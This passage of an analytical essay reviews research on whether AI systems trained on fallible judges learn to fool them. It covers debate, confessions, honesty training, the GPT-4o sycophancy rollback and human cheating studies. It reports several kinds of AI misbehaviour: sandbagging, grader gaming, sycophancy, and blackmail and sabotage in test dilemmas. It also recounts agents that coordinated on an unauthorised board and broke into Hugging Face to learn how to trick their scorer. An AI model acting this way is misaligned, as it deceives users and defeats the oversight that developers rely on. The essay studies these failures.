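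Later results were more encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported the first experimental evidence that debate works as oversight on a realistic task. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about texts that the judges could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate.

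These figures describe judges watching debates, but the argument about score gaps is about using verdicts as rewards. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) approached this question by letting the strong model choose which answer to defend. Judges did slightly worse with debate than with consultancy when the model chose correctly, but debate made them less likely to accept its answer when it chose wrongly. Training on verdicts from debate would therefore be less likely to amplify the model's mistakes.

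*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a model to win approval made its judges less accurate. The opponent probably matters, because a misleading argument has to survive a reply from an opponent that can win by exposing it. Kenton and colleagues, whose maths model learned to exploit a weak judge, also found that training with debate reduced this exploitation.

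The newest work is less favourable to AI judges. A judge can score well after a debate because it already knew the answer, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed beforehand. Debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments. Accuracy didn't improve with consultancy either, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

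Without the adjustment for earlier beliefs, the results for AI judges are mixed. The table shows two of them, along with the crossover calculated from the earlier formula. The calculation assumes that the judge-modelling rule is 10,000 bits longer than the honest rule and that all the judge's errors are predictable.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Crossover before | Crossover after |
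|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | about 16,300 examples | about 21,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | about 16,600 examples | about 13,500 |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Even for GPT-5.2, debate removed more than a third of the errors but postponed the crossover by only about a third. An improvement of this size reduces the advantage of modelling the judge but doesn't eliminate it.

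*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the labels that a weak judge would supply for training. The judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and in debate it also sees a critic's stance or argument. The paper presents this as an improvement on judging the answer alone or with a consultant. It also cites a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate and a contest over backdoors hidden in code. For a given difference in skill between overseer and system, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. If that pattern holds in training, debate would have to keep improving to stop the score gap from widening.

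### Confessions

A different approach leaves the rating of the main answer unchanged and asks the system for a second output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report, called a confession, after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a system that cheated can admit it and be rewarded for the admission without losing the reward it got by cheating.

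In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is then the "path of least resistance". They imagine a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating is the better strategy for the answer. If a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, and the judge accepts a true admission more often than that, admitting the trick scores higher.

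In general, honesty pays in a confession when

probability that the judge accepts a true admission > probability that the judge accepts a false denial

This condition can hold even if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Barak and colleagues expect it to hold often because a system that cheated deliberately can show how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

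An experiment tested this idea by deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

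This experiment is the clearest demonstration that changing the scoring can make honesty the better strategy even when the judge is easy to fool. It is weaker evidence about whether the system learned to tell the truth or to predict what the judge would accept. Either kind of system would confess here, because the judge accepted true confessions. The two would behave differently only where a lie would score higher, and this experiment was designed around faults that are easy to confirm once someone points them out.

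OpenAI reports that, on tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often the model disobeyed and how often it then failed to confess. If it had disobeyed in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. Most failures to confess came from confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

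Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure rather than say it was unsure. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model reads that a score above 50% will prevent its release. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to avoid that threshold. This result hints that the method is weakest at getting models to confess their motives, which are harder for a judge to confirm than wrong answers.

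Critics focused on that weakness in an online discussion of the post. One described an AI that tampers with a measurement in a way people would find hard to notice. When asked to confess, the AI says that all is well, as a person would after looking at the visible signs. Checking that statement is as hard as checking the original work, so the judge again makes errors that reward dishonesty. The critic accepted that confessions should work for blatant cheating and for systems that are bad at predicting which lies will succeed, but did not expect them to keep working as systems improved.

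One of the method's developers replied that a system that makes such predictions imperfectly is safer admitting what it did, since it can supply the evidence. The critic answered with an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. If both outcomes carry the same penalty, silence is fifty times less likely to be penalized. Developers can reverse this by making the penalty for concealment more than fifty times the penalty for inaccuracy, but the penalty they need grows without limit as the chance of detection falls. The developer said that they were exploring heavy penalties for omissions and giving the judge more computing time than the system it judges.

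Another participant suggested that developers plant opportunities to cheat. Because they would know about these in advance, they could reward a system for reporting cheats that no ordinary judge would detect. This removes the score gap on the planted cases, but the system may not report cheats in other cases, particularly if it can recognise which ones are planted.

Confessions also leave the rewards for the main answer unchanged. OpenAI presents them as a way to reveal bad behaviour, but they do not prevent it, so a system trained this way could still tell its judge what the judge wants to hear and then admit it in its confession.

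### Teaching honesty directly

In the remaining experiments, researchers try to change what a system is inclined to do before ratings reward or penalise it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at Anthropic. The main tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They cover misconduct in general, and only partly honesty towards a judge.

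The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. They then tried examples that included more reasoning about ethics, and finally conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about values | about 3% |
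| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice needed far less data and looked much less like the tests. Its quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

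Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. This training mainly changed the measured behaviour, which Kutasov and colleagues warn makes remaining problems harder to detect. The model trained on advice did better on both the tests and the audits, which is some evidence that its behaviour changed more broadly.

They also changed the starting point more directly, by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers think that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the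 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Starting from a model that shows less judge-modelling can delay its spread, even if the score gap stays the same. A pattern that begins in 1% of answers takes about 19 times as long to reach half of them as one that begins in 22%, according to the simple formula for how patterns spread in training. But the pattern still spreads if it earns more reward.

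Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, the tasks they used targeted harmlessness, so the rewards presumably supported the behaviour the model had learned from the documents. A harder test of the argument about fallible judges would follow the same preparation with rewards that favour pleasing falsehoods. The researchers say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in an environment that encourages it.

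Other attempts to change the starting point have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs between its initial and later training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on the two kinds of document scored about the same. OpenAI calls these early results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. The model, the documents and the later training all differed from Anthropic's, and any of these differences could explain why the results disagree.

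In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests that the agents had not optimised for. But the researchers chose these problems partly because the success of a fix can be measured with an objective benchmark, whereas the score gap arises where a fallible judge has to decide.

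Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than the result of one experiment, and it doesn't contradict the finding that some training carries over well. But it matters for any plan that relies on a good starting point, because modern training covers many kinds of task. A system that is honest in conversation may not be honest when it writes code for an automated grader, and little would then stop the rewards from teaching it to model the grader.

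Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, developers who read only a model's answers and written reasoning will find it harder to tell whether their training has made the model honest or only changed how it behaves on their tests.

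## What deployed systems and rated people do

Companies also train chatbots on the approval of real users, and many people work under judges they could fool. These settings are not controlled experiments, so it is harder to establish why something happened. But the judges are people with their own blind spots, whereas most of the experiments used models or programs.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

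In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

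OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

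Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more in total when

3w > 1 − w

which means when w is above a quarter. Raising the weight from 20% to 30% would reverse what training favours. Several small changes could add up in the same way, which fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

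OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release:

| Check | What it found | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good results | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model | It measured approval, which sycophancy can raise |
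| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | The company gave more weight to the users' reaction |

The trial had the same weakness as Karnofsky's audit panel, because its users were the same kind of people whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train the model. The expert testers were more independent, and OpenAI later said it had been wrong to overrule them. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good.

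Users' ratings also depended on when OpenAI collected them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only a user's first reaction to a flattering reply, though the user may regret acting on it a month later.

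The episode is good evidence that the score gap exists in commercial training, since a signal from real users probably helped to make a widely used model less candid. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode also does not show that the model predicted what its users believed, because a general habit of agreeing would have earned the same approval. Memory of a particular user could in principle help a model tailor its answers to that user's beliefs. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

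### Sycophancy in current models

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and only some of them involve a departure from the truth. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines how sycophancy emerges in training, uses three existing tests:

- how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user disputes it
- how often a model agrees with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology
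- how often a model goes too far to protect the user's self-image

Only the first test has right answers, so it comes closest to showing that a model abandoned an answer it knew was correct. But even in that test, an honest model that was unsure might reasonably treat the user's objection as evidence.

In real conversations, sycophancy seems to vary most by subject. In 2026 Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage of the study quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Relationships accounted for 12% of all the guidance conversations,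 so about a third of the sycophantic ones must have been about relationships.

An honest answer is hard to define on these subjects, as Karnofsky argued about the gender relations of early societies. Claude also usually hears only one side in a conversation about a relationship. The classifier could detect an answer that leaned towards the user, but it couldn't show what Claude would have said to someone who wanted to hear the opposite. Anthropic used the results in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the rates may differ in later models.

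Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared the answers models gave to users who leaned opposite ways on the same decision. They wrote a pair of opposing opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

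In that experiment, 1,500 people each made ten of the decisions, some with a chatbot's help and some without. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the difference rose to 59 points. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

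So users' approval doesn't keep rising with flattery. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount people like best. This removes one reason to expect ever more sycophantic products, but it doesn't show that the models are honest. A system that predicted its users well would also flatter them only until they began to dislike it, so we would expect moderate, stable sycophancy from either a partly honest system or a skilful flatterer.

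Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's trial, in which users liked a model that turned out to be too sycophantic. The more sycophantic chatbot in this study went well beyond what other companies' models did, and people rated it after using it to make a decision, whereas a thumbs-up in ordinary conversation rewards a single reply.

Users also seem to allow for some bias in their adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push those choices further apart. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with correct answers. If users know that an adviser tends to agree with them, they can discount its agreement and still learn from the facts it mentions.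 The more sycophantic version weakened this effect, perhaps because people had not learned to expect so much flattery. A judge who learns to expect a system's bias makes fewer predictable errors until the system's behaviour changes again.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators used AI models to help them read the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked.

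In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks were especially likely to look for a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents therefore had little need to steal answers, but they carried on for days. From a paper describing the test, they had concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that got the flag in the wrong way. They called agents that had already seen their flag "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look at theirs. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the message board was about making a false success look genuine. The agents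 hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer judged them.

The agents' written reasoning supports the same reading. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources the group could share. When agents considered falsifying the record of their actions, they were almost always thinking about the automated scorer and rarely about deceiving people.

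This is close to the judge-modelling rule in one respect, because the agents predicted what their judge would look at and conclude, and planned their behaviour around it. But it is weak evidence that training on ratings teaches a system the psychology of a human judge, for several reasons.

The agents took their theory of the judge from a document, while a system that models a human judge has to infer the person's mistaken beliefs from ratings or from general knowledge of people. The agents' judge was also an automatic process with rules they could look up. An agent doesn't need to know anything about vanity or misconceptions to work out that a scorer will search a record for the first appearance of the flag. The agents were also trying to pass a test that many of them knew they couldn't pass honestly, whereas Karnofsky's argument concerns ordinary questions, on which a system could have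 told the truth and lost only a few points.

The agents' theory was also wrong, because OpenAI had not included the check they expected. According to METR, they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. So even very capable agents can lose points by mispredicting how they will be judged.

Much of this behaviour also has a simpler explanation, which is that a model can learn to look for loopholes in its scoring without representing what anybody believes. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in 2025 that reinforcement learning can lead models to find unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Its own logs of model tests include what it calls "grader gaming", or exploiting a gap in an automatic scoring system. In coding tests, for example, models switched off checks in a program or added code that worked only for the test.

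The test itself may have encouraged the agents to think about scoring. One reader, commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out that the test's instructions told agents to hack and warned that the wrong method would fail, and that an unusually high proportion of the tasks were impossible. NIST cites a study in which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases when researchers made standard tests impossible. More capable models generally cheated more, which is some evidence that models exploit scorers more as their capability grows, at least when honest work can't succeed.

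Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score. Several risked failing their own task by running experiments that would help the others cheat. The agents that recruited them often chose ones with little budget left, or argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to make even a small sacrifice.

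METR could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded that question. They also had no access to the main model involved and relied heavily on AI models to analyse the records, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. OpenAI could remove information from the report, although METR says nothing removed was important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues, which changed what models believed about their grader and measured the effect, are therefore better evidence that such beliefs influence behaviour. METR's report shows how far agents may go, without anyone prompting them, once they believe that the scoring is the obstacle to their success.

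### Teachers under pressure to raise scores

Karnofsky's reply to the simplicity objection, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, relies on an analogy with people who learn how their supervisors judge them. The analogy combines the claim that people model their judges with the claim that they use those models to mislead the judges. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), studied cheating by teachers and school administrators in Chicago, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and then rose little or fell the next, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as half the class giving the same answers to a block of hard questions. Honest classes rarely show both signs. They estimated that serious cheating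 occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

In 2002 the school system let them check their method. A few weeks after the usual one, more than 100 classes took a second test under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain since the previous year, in points on the test's scale.

| Classes | Gain on the usual test | Gain on the controlled retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
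| Large gains but no suspicious answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes' gains fell to about the level of the randomly chosen classes, while the gains in the apparently good teachers' classes persisted. This is strong evidence that the method identified real cheating.

Cheating also became more common when low scores had worse consequences. From 1996, a school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could eventually lose all its staff. From 1997, pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. Under Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, 1.1% of classes cheated on any one subject's test. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the threat of probation raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the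 rule on moving up raised it by about 0.65. Together, the two increases are about as large as the original rate. The rate did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy.

Teachers were also more likely to cheat when cheating was easier or gained them more. Cheating was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. It was 65% less common in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two tests.

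This supports Karnofsky's view that some people learn how their judge measures them and exploit it. But most teachers apparently did not cheat in this way, even after the incentives increased. The estimate is a minimum, because the method misses moderate cheating and subtler tricks such as giving pupils extra time. The teachers who cheated were exploiting a test, much as NIST's models exploited a scoring program, and they didn't need to understand anyone's blind spots. The study can't show why the others refrained. Some may have been honest and others afraid of being caught.

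### People who could lie without being caught

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) analyses a type of experiment in which fear of being caught matters much less. Someone rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result, and receives more money for reporting a higher number. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the whole group's reports with how often each number should come up.

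The final version of the paper, from 2019, combines 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It uses a scale on which 0 means a group earned what honest reports would have earned on average, and 1 means everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 for each spot, honest reports would average $3.50, the maximum would be $6, and a group with the average score would claim about $4.09 per roll.

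The most that a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and larger sums had almost no effect on how much people lied. People who reported repeatedly claimed less, so they did not lie more with practice. *The truth about lies* (2019), an analysis of 565 experiments that also covers other kinds of task, describes earlier findings about when people are dishonest as partly unclear and contradictory. The finding that people lie little on average is therefore better established than the reasons for it.

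Abeler and his co-authors investigated those reasons in experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two results. When the researchers increased the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied after a low draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A fixed dislike of lying can't explain the increase, because the lie was the same in both cases.

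High reports looked more suspicious when high draws were rare. Suppose a third of the people with low draws lie. If 10 people in 100 draw the high result, 30 of the other 90 will falsely claim it, so three-quarters of all high reports are false. If 60 draw it, only about 13 of the other 40 will lie, and fewer than a fifth of high reports are false. In another experiment, people exaggerated less when the researchers could see their true result, even though they still faced no penalty for lying. In studies with a die, people also claimed the second-highest number more often than chance would produce, perhaps to gain money without looking too lucky.

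In the explanations that survived these tests, people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. So the people in these experiments did model their judge, even one who had no power over their pay. Karnofsky's reply treats knowledge of the judge as a reason to abandon honesty, but here it often made people more restrained, because they cared what the judge would think of them.

The experiments are an imperfect comparison with work, because the sums were small next to what is at stake in a career and a false report about a die harms nobody in particular. Neither these studies nor the one in Chicago examined employees telling supervisors what they wanted to hear, which would be the closest human parallel to Karnofsky's example.

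### Why people are a poor guide to trained networks

Karnofsky also compares training with evolution. People pursue power, status and pleasure rather than offspring, which he takes as a warning that an AI may end up with aims its developers didn't intend. But, as Turner argued, the same history suggests that selection need not produce creatures that pursue whatever it rewards. So a network might not end up seeking its judge's approval if training works like evolution, though it might if training works like an employee's first year in a job.

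Neither comparison fits well. An employee works out what a supervisor rewards by thinking about it, and starts the job with a character already formed. During the employee's childhood, parents and friends could often check what they said, and remembered the lies. Evolution had also shaped people for life in groups where those known to be dishonest fared worse. A supervisor's rating can change what the employee does, but it can do little to remake their values.

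People in the dice experiments could be paid for a lie without becoming more inclined to lie again, but each rewarded lie makes a network slightly more likely to repeat it. The finding that people did not lie more with practice therefore offers little reassurance about networks.

Karnofsky doubts that developers could easily train in the ethical constraints that hold people back, because they can penalize only the misconduct that someone notices. He doubts audits for the same reason. The wish to be seen as honest is no easier to train in. A person may care what a stranger thinks even when nothing depends on it, but ordinary training rewards a network for looking honest only when the judge's suspicion lowers its score. Networks that learn from human writing may pick up some of people's reluctance to lie, but that writing also contains flattery and cheating.

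Studies of people also find a mix, in which some lie whenever they gain from it, some never do, and many lie a little. A training run produces one network, and knowing that most people are fairly honest doesn't tell us which of them it will resemble. A network's faults can also affect far more people. A dishonest teacher in Chicago affected one class, whereas OpenAI was offering a single default personality to 500 million people a week when its update went wrong.
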